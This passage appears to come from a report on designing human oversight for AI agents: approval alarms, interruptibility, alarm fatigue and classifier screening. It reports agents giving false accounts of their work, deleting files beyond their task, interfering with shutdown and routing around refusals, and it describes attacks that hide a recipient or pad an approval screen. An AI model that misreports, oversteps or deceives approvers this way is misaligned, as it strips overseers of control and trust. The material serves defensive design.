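As an agent gets better at avoiding catastrophes, a person must watch it longer to collect examples of what to block. In Pong, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation and the agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. After the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations, and collecting the same number of examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

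Later robotics methods learn more from each intervention, and *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two of them. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the person's correction need not be close to the best action. HIL-SERL stores the corrections themselves as training data. *UniIntervene++* also trains an intervention agent that decides when to take over, what to do and when to hand back control, with a person available if it fails. This agent keeps learning alongside the robot's policy, whereas the blocker in *Trial without Error* stayed fixed while the game-playing agent changed. Continued learning could help the intervention agent keep up with new behaviour, but it can still miss a danger that nobody has shown it.

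### What rewards teach a language model about asking

An agent interrupts a person when it asks a question, and training affects how often it asks. If training rewards the agent only for finishing the task, asking increases the reward only when the answer improves the result, and taking up the person's time doesn't reduce the reward.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, compared different rewards for a model with 36 billion parameters. They made precise software tasks vague and let the agent question a simulated user who knew the original request. The task reward measured how well the agent located the code that needed changing. A second reward covered questions:

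- +0.05 if the user could answer every question from the original request
- −0.1 for each question that the user had to think about but couldn't answer
- −0.5 for each question that would send the user off to do more work, such as reading code

A third reward covered the user's preferences, such as being asked all questions at the start. The table shows the task score and the share of sessions that required little user effort. A session with a wrong answer and no questions counts as high-effort because the user has to find and fix the mistake.

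| Rewards used in training | Task score | Low-effort sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.6 | 43.7% |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5% |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% |
| Task and questions | 55.5 | 87.2% |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6% |

Training with only the task reward improved the agent's work but not the experience of the person answering its questions. Adding the reward for questions slightly more than doubled the share of low-effort sessions and left the task score almost unchanged. That share doesn't show whether the agent asked more or fewer questions. A language model simulated the users in training, though Sun and colleagues report higher satisfaction on coding tasks in a follow-up study with real users.

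These penalties correspond to c, the loss from asking a question, in the earlier calculation of when to ask. The maximum task reward is 1, so a question with a penalty of 0.5 is worthwhile only if it raises the expected task reward by at least 0.5. The training method raises any negative total to zero, so the penalties don't lower the score of a run that earns nothing for the task.

*Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) penalises questions indirectly, by discounting the final reward for each step of the conversation. With a discount factor of 0.95, three questions reduce a reward of 1 to about 0.86. *IntentRL* (2026), which trains a 7-billion-parameter model to clarify research requests, penalises the agent from its first repeated question.

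### Paying for useful questions

A penalty alone can teach an agent to stay silent. Trinh and colleagues, whose benchmark hides three to five pieces of information in each task, also tried rewarding questions. They trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a reward of +0.3 for a question that targeted hidden information and −0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end, the model received a further reward equal to the share of the hidden information it had found.

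In a task with four gaps, a useful question therefore earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and a useless one loses 0.1. Asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of hitting a gap exceeds 0.1 ÷ 0.65, or about 15%. An agent trained on this reward would learn to accept five useless questions for each useful one, a ratio that a busy engineer might not accept.

The model trained on 120 tasks in each of two fields, database queries and software, with 30 more held back for testing. Training improved the precision of its questions and the share of gaps it resolved. It also completed more tasks, although the reward didn't depend on completion. Training in one field also improved results in the other, though by less, which suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of typical database questions.

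Every task in that benchmark has something missing, so the model never practised on a task where it should have asked no questions. Sun and colleagues included one precise request for every 12 vague ones, and report that their agent learned to ask only when necessary.

Another difficulty is deciding which questions were useful when nobody has listed the gaps. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) rewards a question only if it brings out information that the assistant didn't already have. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) measures usefulness with a second model that stays fixed during training:

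> reward for a question = log(probability of the correct result after the answer ÷ probability before it)

If an answer raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the agent's reward for asking the question is about 1.4 before weighting. If the probability stays at 80%, the reward is zero. Keeping the second model fixed prevents the agent from raising its reward by shifting the estimates. The method needs a known correct result for each training task, which rules out much everyday work.

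The order of an agent's questions also matters because people stop answering. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains one version of an assistant with a patient simulated user and another with a simulated user who may leave at an unknown moment. The hypothesis is that the second version will learn to ask its most valuable questions first.

Reported gains can be large. *SpeakRL* (2025), which rewards both the timing and the content of questions, reports a success rate 80% higher than its base model's and about 5% higher than Claude Sonnet 4.0's. Commercial models have also improved on the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues, where GPT-5.4 resolved 25% of the gaps and passed 9% of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 resolved 53% and passed 29%. Both models' questions had a precision of 53%. The scores don't show whether OpenAI trained the newer model to ask questions.

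Written instructions take less effort than training. In Scale AI's *HiL-Dynamics*, detailed guidance on when to ask improved every coding agent tested, but the agents still failed to ask when they should have. A developer who can't retrain a model can start with written instructions and use the harness to make the agent ask the most important questions.

None of these rewards measures danger, so an agent that has all the information it needs earns nothing for checking before a risky deletion unless the designer adds a reward for doing so.

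### An agent that reasons about being stopped

Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from past interruptions. A language model can also infer from general knowledge that being stopped would keep it from finishing its task, even if nobody interrupted it during training. Correcting the update rule would not prevent that inference.

Orseau and Armstrong extend their result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They present it as a counterexample to the claim that a very intelligent agent would necessarily resist being shut down. But their proof treats the interruption mechanism as part of the agent and outside the world the agent learns about. A coding agent can find the harness's files and stop command on the same computer as its work, so the mechanism is part of the world it learns about.

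Yudkowsky treats interruptibility as one part of corrigibility, the broader problem of building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct the mistakes they made in building it. The off-switch game gives one reason for a reasoning agent to accept a stop, but that reason holds only while the agent is uncertain about the value of its action. Researchers have reported language models interfering with shutdown in tests. A stop that runs outside the model doesn't depend on what the model learned in training, as long as the agent has no permission to change the harness or the stop's code.

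## What an alarm should tell the person who receives it

As in the off-switch game, an approval request helps only if the person's answer depends on what the action would do. An engineer who sees only "Run database command?" can't tell what the command would do.

A designer can therefore work out what an alarm should contain from the decision the person has to make. A fact belongs in the alarm if it could change the answer, and the earlier figures show how much such a fact can be worth. An action gains 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 30 with probability 0.3, so an engineer who knows nothing more should refuse it and get 0. Now add a line, such as "some of these accounts have paid orders", that appears for 80% of harmful deletions and 10% of harmless ones. The engineer refuses when the line appears and allows the rest, which is worth

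> 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 30 = 4.5

That line is worth 4.5, minus the time it takes to read. The run's internal identifier can't change the engineer's answer, so it has no value to the engineer, but the harness needs it to match the answer to the request.

### What is happening, what it means and what happens next

Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness describes how people such as pilots keep track of a changing situation. Its three levels are perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A person can reach one level without the next. An engineer might read a delete command without realising that it covers paying customers, or know about the customers but wrongly assume that a backup exists.

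The theory says nothing about AI agents, but its levels are a useful check on whether an alarm leaves something out.

| Level | The person's question | Fields in the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is happening? | The exact action and its target; what the person originally asked for; what the agent has already done |
| Comprehension | What does it mean? | The action's effects; why the alarm fired |
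| Projection | What happens next? | Whether anyone can undo the action; the options; the deadline; what happens if nobody answers |

Many approval prompts stop at the first level. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Uninformative approval prompts contributed to the misuse in 31 of the reports. Problems of any kind with users' review contributed in 105, mostly because people had switched the prompts off.

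In one example from the study, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. Codex showed a prompt containing a shell script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and searched for the result. The script's effect can be described in one line, as replacing "hello" with "replaced" in a file called foo, but the user has to know several command-line tools to work that out from the script. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains.

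The 31 reports show that people have approved actions they could not interpret. They don't show how often prompts mislead people, because they come from users and researchers who chose to publish them, and 83 of the 290 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm.

### Finding the facts for each field

An alarm should name the target that the command will actually affect. In one of the reports, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, because the command line treats an unescaped "~" as shorthand for that directory. Showing the full path in a prompt would have given the user a chance to refuse a command that looked harmless as typed.

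Effects are harder to find because the harness can't always work them out from the command. For a database deletion, it can first run a harmless query that counts the matching accounts and checks them for orders. For files, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that lets a command run but holds its changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. Before deciding, the user reviews a list of files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could inspect the changes corrected the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them.

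Reading a secret is irreversible, so YoloFS prompts the user before a program opens a sensitive file. If a malicious component tries to read the user's login key while an agent is building a project, an ordinary prompt would show the build command, which looks harmless. YoloFS instead prompts the user to allow or deny a read of the key file. This doesn't work for e-mails or payments, because a local filesystem can't hold them back.

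The person needs to see the original request to judge whether an action fits the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 115 software practitioners about permission decisions. Of the 107 who answered the detailed questions on permissions, 67.3% said they were less likely to allow an action that didn't match the task. The request may be hours old by the time an alarm fires, so the alarm should quote it rather than use the agent's summary, which could repeat the misunderstanding that caused the problem.

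How careful the person needs to be depends partly on whether the action can be undone. Among the cases in which Zhong and colleagues could tell what happened to the files, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how an action can be rolled back, with stronger warnings when it can't. They base this advice on practitioners' accounts of their decisions. The practitioners described deletion as a serious risk, and one relied on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable. The study did not test whether telling people if an action can be undone leads to better decisions.

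If an alarm says whether an action can be undone, that line can do harm if it is wrong. A backup may be a week old, or it may not include the table that the agent is about to change. "Backup from 02:00 today" is more useful than "recoverable" because the engineer can check it.

### Two alarms for the same deletion

In the running example, the agent is about to delete all 40 apparent test accounts. A poor alarm might look like this:

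```
The agent needs to run a database command to finish
cleaning up test data.

[Allow]   [Deny]
```

The wording is accurate as far as the agent knows, and it would fit a harmless command equally well. A good alarm for the same step gives the engineer the facts:

```
PERMANENTLY DELETE 40 ACCOUNTS from the live customer database

Why this needs you:  3 accounts have paid orders from the past month
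                     (1043, 2210, 3187)
You asked:           "Delete the test accounts from the customer
                     database"  (Monday 13:52)
How chosen:          "test" appears in the name or e-mail address
Also removed:        the accounts' order history
Undo:                none; backup from 02:00 today, restored by the
                     database team
Done so far:         search only; nothing deleted
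No answer by 18:00:  request expires; nothing deleted

[Delete the other 37]  [Refuse]  [Delete all 40]  [See accounts]

> Agent's explanation (not checked)
```

Each line could affect what the engineer does:

| Field | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Action and target | The engineer knows that this is a deletion, how large it is, and that it affects live data. |
| Reason for the alarm | The engineer can check three accounts instead of searching through 40. |
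| Original request | The engineer can see that paying customers fall outside the job. |
| How the accounts were chosen | The engineer can question the search itself. |
| Effects | The engineer learns that order records, which the accounts team may need, would go too. |
| Undo | The engineer knows that a wrong "yes" means asking another team to restore a backup. |
| Done so far | The engineer knows that a refusal leaves all 40 accounts intact. If 12 were already gone, refusing would not be enough. |
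| Options | The engineer can approve the useful part of the job without another round of questions. |
| Deadline and result of silence | The engineer can finish a meeting first, because waiting does no damage. |

The line explaining how the agent chose the accounts matters most in the harder version of the example, where the alarm can't flag the free-trial customer's account. An engineer who reads that the agent matched only on the word "test" may remember a customer called Testa and open the list of accounts.

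The options an alarm offers need as much care as the facts it reports. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that an interface for intervening should present or suggest possible steps, and make an intervention quick to start and possible to revise. Here the harness can suggest deleting only 37 of the accounts, because its own rule flagged the other three. If the only options were "allow" and "deny", the engineer would have to either deny the whole request and explain why, or approve it and hope that deleting the three flagged accounts does no harm.

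A refusal can also apply to one action or to the whole approach, and Salerno and colleagues suggest separating the two. One practitioner told them that after several refusals the agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still keeping to the limits. For the test accounts, the alarm could offer "not this command" and "don't delete any accounts" as separate replies.

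An "always allow" button needs its own explanation, and Joshi requires the harness to show what a standing approval covers before saving it. An engineer who would click "always allow" without hesitating would hesitate over "always allow deletions from the customer database."

### The three parts of an A2H packet

*A2H* (Liang, Cui et al., 2026) proposes a standard way for agents to find and contact people. An agent asks for help when its confidence in the next action is below a threshold, when the action is irreversible, or when the agent is stuck in a loop or has used up its steps. It then sends a packet stating why it needs a person, what has happened, and what input it requires.

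In the test-account example, the reason for the alarm would be that three of the 40 accounts have paid orders. The context would cover the request, the search and the proposed deletion. The required input would be whether to delete all 40 accounts, only the 37 without paid orders, or none.

The required input is the most useful part because it forces the agent to ask for something specific. A message such as "There may be a problem with some accounts" leaves the engineer to guess what the agent wants. A2H has four message types, and each sets the form of the reply:

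- a permission request, answered with allow or deny
- a clarification, answered by choosing an option
- a solicitation, answered with missing data such as a file or an access key
- a notification, which needs no reply

The packet has no separate field for whether the action can be undone, the deadline, or what happens if no one replies. A developer could include these under context, but a context containing only a log of the agent's searches would also meet the definition. The permission type allows only a yes or no, so approving 37 of the 40 deletions would take a clarification instead.

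Liang and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a simulated agent repairing a web service. The agent asks an engineer which of two configuration files to change. It then asks permission to restart the servers, showing the changes it has made beside a red approval button. The engineer would also need to know whether the restart interrupts customers and how to reverse it. The protocol has not been tested with people.

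### Who should write the alarm

In A2H, the agent writes the message, so anything it misunderstands about the action can end up in the description. Among the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues in which the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Another 11% gave a false account, such as claiming to have fixed bugs that were still there. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

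The problem is worse when an attacker controls the agent, because the attacker can choose how the agent describes its actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to e-mail a report to a manager. The compromised agent adds the attacker as a hidden recipient. Its description of the e-mail is correct except that it omits this recipient.

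Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved this approval request when they saw only the agent's description, but all refused it when they saw a panel that a separate program had built from the actual call, with both recipients in the title. One model had approved it on the grounds that the action exactly matched the user's request.

Joshi's rule requires an approval request to show the harness's own reason before the agent's words, in a separate labelled row. Otherwise, a dangerous command can appear under a calm explanation from the agent. Tests of this rule passed in Crewroom, but the later self-assessment did not check the corresponding item. Such tests show that the text appears in the right order, but they don't measure whether people make better decisions.

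The harness can assemble most of the good alarm from sources that don't depend on the agent's account:

- The action and target come from the held call.
- The original request comes from the message the person typed.
- The harness's log supplies what the agent has already done.
- The rule or monitor that raised the alarm supplies the reason.
- The developer of the tool states in advance whether its actions can be undone, and the harness looks up the latest backup.
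- The harness's settings supply the deadline and what happens without an answer.

The agent's explanation can still help the engineer, for example by showing why the agent thought the accounts were unused. It belongs at the end of the alarm, labeled as unchecked. If the monitor is a language model, its reason for raising the alarm needs a label too, because it can also be wrong.

Even text from the harness can mislead if its numbers come from the wrong source. In Joshi's trial with an overloaded model service, Crewroom sent 18 requests, but its screen never showed more than "try 2 of 10" because the counter restarted after each wait. The log recorded only three attempts. Joshi's rule is to take every number from the record that controlled the behaviour, and to count what matters to the person. An alarm about a failing payment should therefore count the payment requests sent, including automatic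 retries.

Questions from the agent are an exception, since only the agent can put its uncertainty into words. The harness can still attach the action that depends on the answer. Without it, requests to approve different actions can look the same. In a test of the Model Context Protocol's question feature, Kodathala and colleagues found that the request to approve a payment of 10 to one account was identical to the request to approve a payment of 10,000 to another. Both payments went ahead after the user's side accepted. The protocol's specification directs sensitive questions to a separate web page instead.

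### Binding the answer to the action on screen

The harness has to make sure that the action the person sees is the action that runs. Even if the alarm is accurate, the action could change after the person approves it. Running a saved copy of the call prevents this, but the person may still have seen a misleading description of the call.

Kodathala and colleagues built a system for this called ASU, short for Agent Step-Up. It works in five steps:

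1. A gateway on a separate machine receives the proposed call and turns it into a standard record of the tool, every argument and every recipient or target.
2. It computes a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the record changes.
3. It builds the approval screen from the same record and shows it on the person's phone.
4. If the person approves, the phone signs a message that contains the digest, using a key that the agent can't reach.
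5. The gateway runs the stored call once. If the agent submits different arguments, the gateway refuses them.

An agent with approval to delete 37 test accounts could not delete 40. Some widely used software lacks this protection. Kodathala and colleagues could measure it in eight approval mechanisms, and four of them allowed the action to change after approval.

The screen also has to resist tricks in the data it displays. An agent can put thousands of blank characters before a harmful command so that it falls below the edge of the screen, or name an argument "Verified by client" so that it looks like part of the system. ASU therefore follows six rules:

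- It shows the type of each value and puts it in quotation marks, so that different calls never look the same.
- It replaces invisible characters with visible codes and shortens long values, with a button to expand them.
- It keeps names chosen by the agent apart from its own labels.
- It lists every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title.
- It flags program code written directly into a command.
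- It folds away the agent's explanation and marks it as untrusted.

Kodathala and colleagues tested the screen on 609 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. In each pair, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. They also asked the 15 language models to judge 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests.

| Approver and measure | Agent's description | Screen built from the call |
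|---|---|---|
| Program that compares the request with the task: attacks that succeed | 54% | 3% |
| Program that believes the agent's explanation: attacks that succeed | 54% | 54% |
| Language models: attacks refused | 30% | 98% |
| Language models: harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

The agent's explanation was still available on the screen, and the screen gave no protection when the approver believed that explanation. Removing the explanation cut the success rate of those attacks to 5%. The language models mostly ignored the explanation once they had the facts, so it did them no measurable harm.

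The 16% refusal rate for harmless requests is probably an overestimate. Most of those refusals happened because the test messages contained placeholder text, which the models treated as a mistake. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The placeholders still point to a real problem, which is that an approver who sees more details has more to object to, including details that don't matter.

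No people took part in these tests. The program behind the 3% compared the whole screen with the correct action, and Kodathala and colleagues describe this check as better than any person could do. The result shows that the screen contained enough information to stop nearly all the attacks, but not how many of them a busy engineer would notice.

A trustworthy screen on the agent's own computer did as well as the separate phone in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. But no experiment included tampering with that computer's display, which is the attack a phone would protect against.

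Binding also covers only what the record contains. ASU would display "python3 setup.py" and run exactly that, but the person wouldn't know what the script does. Similarly, a person approving an account deletion wouldn't know that the database also deletes the account's order history. The harness has to look up such effects separately and add them to the screen.

### More context, less reading

The main objection to a detailed alarm is that people won't read it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they skim them. About a third said they check the named file, and a quarter said they focus on the command or title. Time pressure, tiredness or too much information sometimes leads 42.1% to cut short or skip their review of the agent's reasoning. These are self-reports, so people probably read less thoroughly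 than they say. Salerno and colleagues conclude that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier, and advise making the important parts easier to find.

*Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested how much detail an alert needs when time is short. In scenes lasting about 17 seconds each, 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers from four simulated drones and clicked on any that became critical. A briefing beforehand covered either most or few of the problems to come.

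A voice assistant announced problems to the participants. For half of them, it described each problem in full, in the order the problems arose, until it ran out of speaking time. For the others, it adjusted its announcements to what the briefing had led them to expect. If a participant already expected drone 3's battery to fail, it might say only "battery low", which left time to announce something unexpected.

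| | Full alerts | Alerts adapted to the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Problems detected, all scenes | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| After a briefing on most problems | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| After a briefing on few problems | 74.5% | 86.0% |

The difference after a briefing on most problems was not statistically significant. Among participants with the adapted assistant, short alerts led to a correct click 95.3% of the time, compared with 97.9% for full ones. The correct click came about half a second sooner after the start of a short alert than after the start of a full one.

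The adapted assistant also chose which problems to announce and when, so the experiment doesn't show that shorter wording alone improved detection. Much of the benefit seems to have come from leaving time to announce problems that arose late. The assistant with full alerts had no speaking time left for the latest problems, and participants detected 47.3% of them, compared with 89.5% when they used the adapted assistant.

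An approval request differs from these alerts because the engineer reads it on a screen, usually has more than a few seconds, and can do permanent damage by guessing wrong. Das and colleagues also knew what their participants had been told, but a harness can't detect what an engineer remembers. Participants caught a smaller share of problems when a short alert could refer to several of them. An alarm can therefore leave out background that the engineer has just read, but it should always name the action and its target.

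The usual answer to the objection is to layer the detail. The first layer contains the information the person needs to make a decision, and the rest is one click away. Herrmann similarly calls for a selective view of the automated process. In the good alarm above, the full list of accounts and the agent's explanation are in a second layer. If space is tight, the time of the original request could go there too.

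An alarm may put the deciding fact where nobody looks. Kodathala and colleagues also tested a screen that showed only the recipient and amount, as many payment confirmations do. With a simulated approver that sometimes missed details, 20% of attacks succeeded with this screen, compared with 6% with the full screen. More succeeded because the short screen left out information such as an extra recipient or the text of a message.

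A designer can choose what goes in the first layer by asking whether each detail could make someone refuse a request they would otherwise approve. The three paying customers could, so they belong there. The 37 account numbers without orders probably couldn't, but in the harder version of the example they include the free-trial customer. The first layer should therefore also have one line on how the agent chose the accounts, to give the engineer a reason to open the list. This way of dividing an alarm is plausible, but none of these studies tested it on people making approval decisions.

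A notification on a locked phone has room for even less. One option Joshi describes is to let people refuse a request from the lock screen but require them to open the full request to approve it. Joshi also advises that "always allow" on a phone should apply only to the current request, because the person can't read there what the approval would cover.

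## Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue sets in as people learn that most alarms need no action. An engineer who has approved 39 harmless deletions in a morning may approve the 40th without reading it, even if it removes a paying customer.

Two other failures can have the same result. In automation bias, a person accepts a system's suggestion even though it is wrong. This can happen on the first request of the day, for example if the agent wrongly describes the accounts as unused and the engineer believes it. Loss of vigilance affects people who watch a long time for something rare. An engineer who has followed an agent's log for two uneventful hours may miss the deletion as it scrolls past, even though there were no alarms to cause fatigue.

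The three failures need different remedies. Cutting the number of alarms reduces fatigue but does not reduce automation bias, and it can worsen loss of vigilance by leaving the person with less to do.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, two of them dangerous, and a monitor flags 90% of dangerous actions and 5% of safe ones. On average, the monitor flags 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 dangerous actions and 998 × 0.05 = 49.9 safe ones. Only 3.5% of these roughly 52 alarms are real, so an engineer who approved every flagged action without reading it would be right more than 96% of the time.

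In general,

> share of alarms that are real = dh ÷ (dh + (1 − d)f)

where d is the share of actions that are dangerous, h the share of dangerous actions the monitor flags, and f the share of safe actions it flags. Because d is so small, the result depends mostly on f.

| Dangerous actions flagged | Safe actions flagged | Alarms per 1,000 actions | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 52 | 3.5% |
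| 100% | 5% | 52 | 3.9% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 | 27% |
| 90% | 0.18% | 4 | 50% |

Raising the share of dangers a monitor catches from 90% to 100% makes its alarms only slightly more believable. Cutting its false alarms by 90% raises the share of alarms that are real from one in 29 to about one in four.

Reducing false alarms usually increases misses. In March 2026, Anthropic published figures for the automated check in Claude Code. The first stage, a fast filter, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which reconsiders flagged actions, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

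If two in every 1,000 actions were dangerous, the filter alone would raise about 87 alarms per 1,000 actions, and 2% of them would be real. Both stages together would raise fewer than six, and 29% would be real, but they would miss a dangerous action about once in 2,900 actions instead of once in 7,600. These miss rates come from only 52 dangerous actions, so the two stages together could plausibly miss between 9% and 30% of dangerous actions.

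The less sensitive monitor can still be safer if a person answers the alarms. Suppose a reviewer refuses 20% of the flagged dangerous actions when there are 87 alarms, but 60% when there are six. The filter alone would then stop 0.934 × 0.20, or 19%, of all dangerous actions, while the two stages together would stop 0.83 × 0.60, or 50%.

Alarm fatigue was a problem in process plants and hospitals long before software agents existed. The plant alarm guideline EEMUA 191 and the standard ISA-18.2 set targets for how many alarms an operator should receive in a given time, so an overloaded operator is a sign of a badly designed system. In hospitals, many patient monitor alarms need no action, and staff who hear them all day can become slower to respond. Fatigue takes a different form with approval requests. A nurse can ignore an alarm, but an agent waiting for approval stays idle until someone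 answers, and the quickest way to get it moving is to click "allow".

### Evidence from Claude Code

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in default for recent versions in the terminal and VS Code.

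Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the data behind that change. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't click "yes" to everything.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if two actions in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8%. Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% with rules such as "any Python command", which permit almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

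Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure how many dangerous commands people catch. The testers knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text was different. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

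| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Having a tester review commands after the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because testers refused just six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. The testers' catch rate is also below the 22% threshold for asking to be worthwhile in the earlier example of a fallible reviewer.

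Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but part of the drop could have another cause. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Fatigue within the session can't explain the early figure, because testers who had answered few prompts still approved five out of six dangerous commands. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from earlier work, or failed to understand the command, a problem that also appears in the misuse reports collected by Zhong and colleagues. They may also have seen no reason to care, since they knew that someone was evaluating them. They were also working in a test environment with none of their own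 files at risk, so a developer might approve "delete the database" there but refuse it at work.

Anthropic also sells the product that the study favours. The company's other evidence points the same way. Among sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

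Two outside companies tested the system. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models with hostile content, and none succeeded in auto mode. But the models also resisted nearly all the attacks with the permission checks switched off, when an average of 0.09% succeeded, so the test provides little evidence about the classifier.

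*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in each reviewer's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

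However, the agents' code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. They treat the drop in comments as a sign of declining effort, but reviewers who approve more code also have fewer changes to request. Nobody planted errors to find out what the reviewers missed. Reviewing code is also slower and more deliberate than answering a permission prompt.

### Ways to ask less often

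Each of the usual remedies removes prompts by giving up some of the control that prompts provide.

| Remedy | How it reduces prompts | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Automated screening | A classifier decides most requests | A person's look at the dangers the classifier misses |
| Sandbox | The agent acts freely where it can do little damage | Tasks that need live data or the open network |
| Standing rules | One decision covers many actions | Judgement about the individual case |
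| Plan approval | One answer covers a whole task | Facts that emerge after the plan |
| Limit on prompts | The harness asks only about the most doubtful actions | Review of everything below the cut-off |

### Automated screening

In auto mode, the harness lets the agent read files and edit those in its project without a check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This keeps the agent from talking the classifier into approving an action, and keeps text on a hostile web page from reaching it.

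After a block, the agent usually tries something safer, and the harness involves the person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore normally wastes one of the agent's attempts and takes none of the person's attention. This is the main advantage over a monitor that sends every alarm to an engineer.

The classifier doesn't have the user's own knowledge of what they meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and in August it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

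A classifier that reads only the command can also miss its effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a build command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because each project defines for itself what "clean" removes. Their system, Caper, works in four steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
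2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and records the files it changes, the secrets it reads and the connections it attempts.
3. A second model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
4. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. With Caper, 7.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems. Caper also blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was safe. These tasks target the weakness that Caper addresses. The gap was smaller on SABER, an existing benchmark, where 6.7% of 682 tasks ended in harm with Caper and 14.8% to 21.2% with the others. One of the six systems was Anthropic's auto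 mode with another company's model as its classifier, so the results don't measure the product that Anthropic sells.

Caper can undo only what happens inside the container, so it could not rehearse deleting 40 accounts from a live customer database on another machine.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, so the harness doesn't have to request approval for each action inside it. This protection doesn't depend on anyone's attention. But someone has to configure every new capability, and Anthropic points out that any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. An agent can practise the clean-up on a sandboxed copy of the customer database, but it has to leave the sandbox to delete the real accounts.

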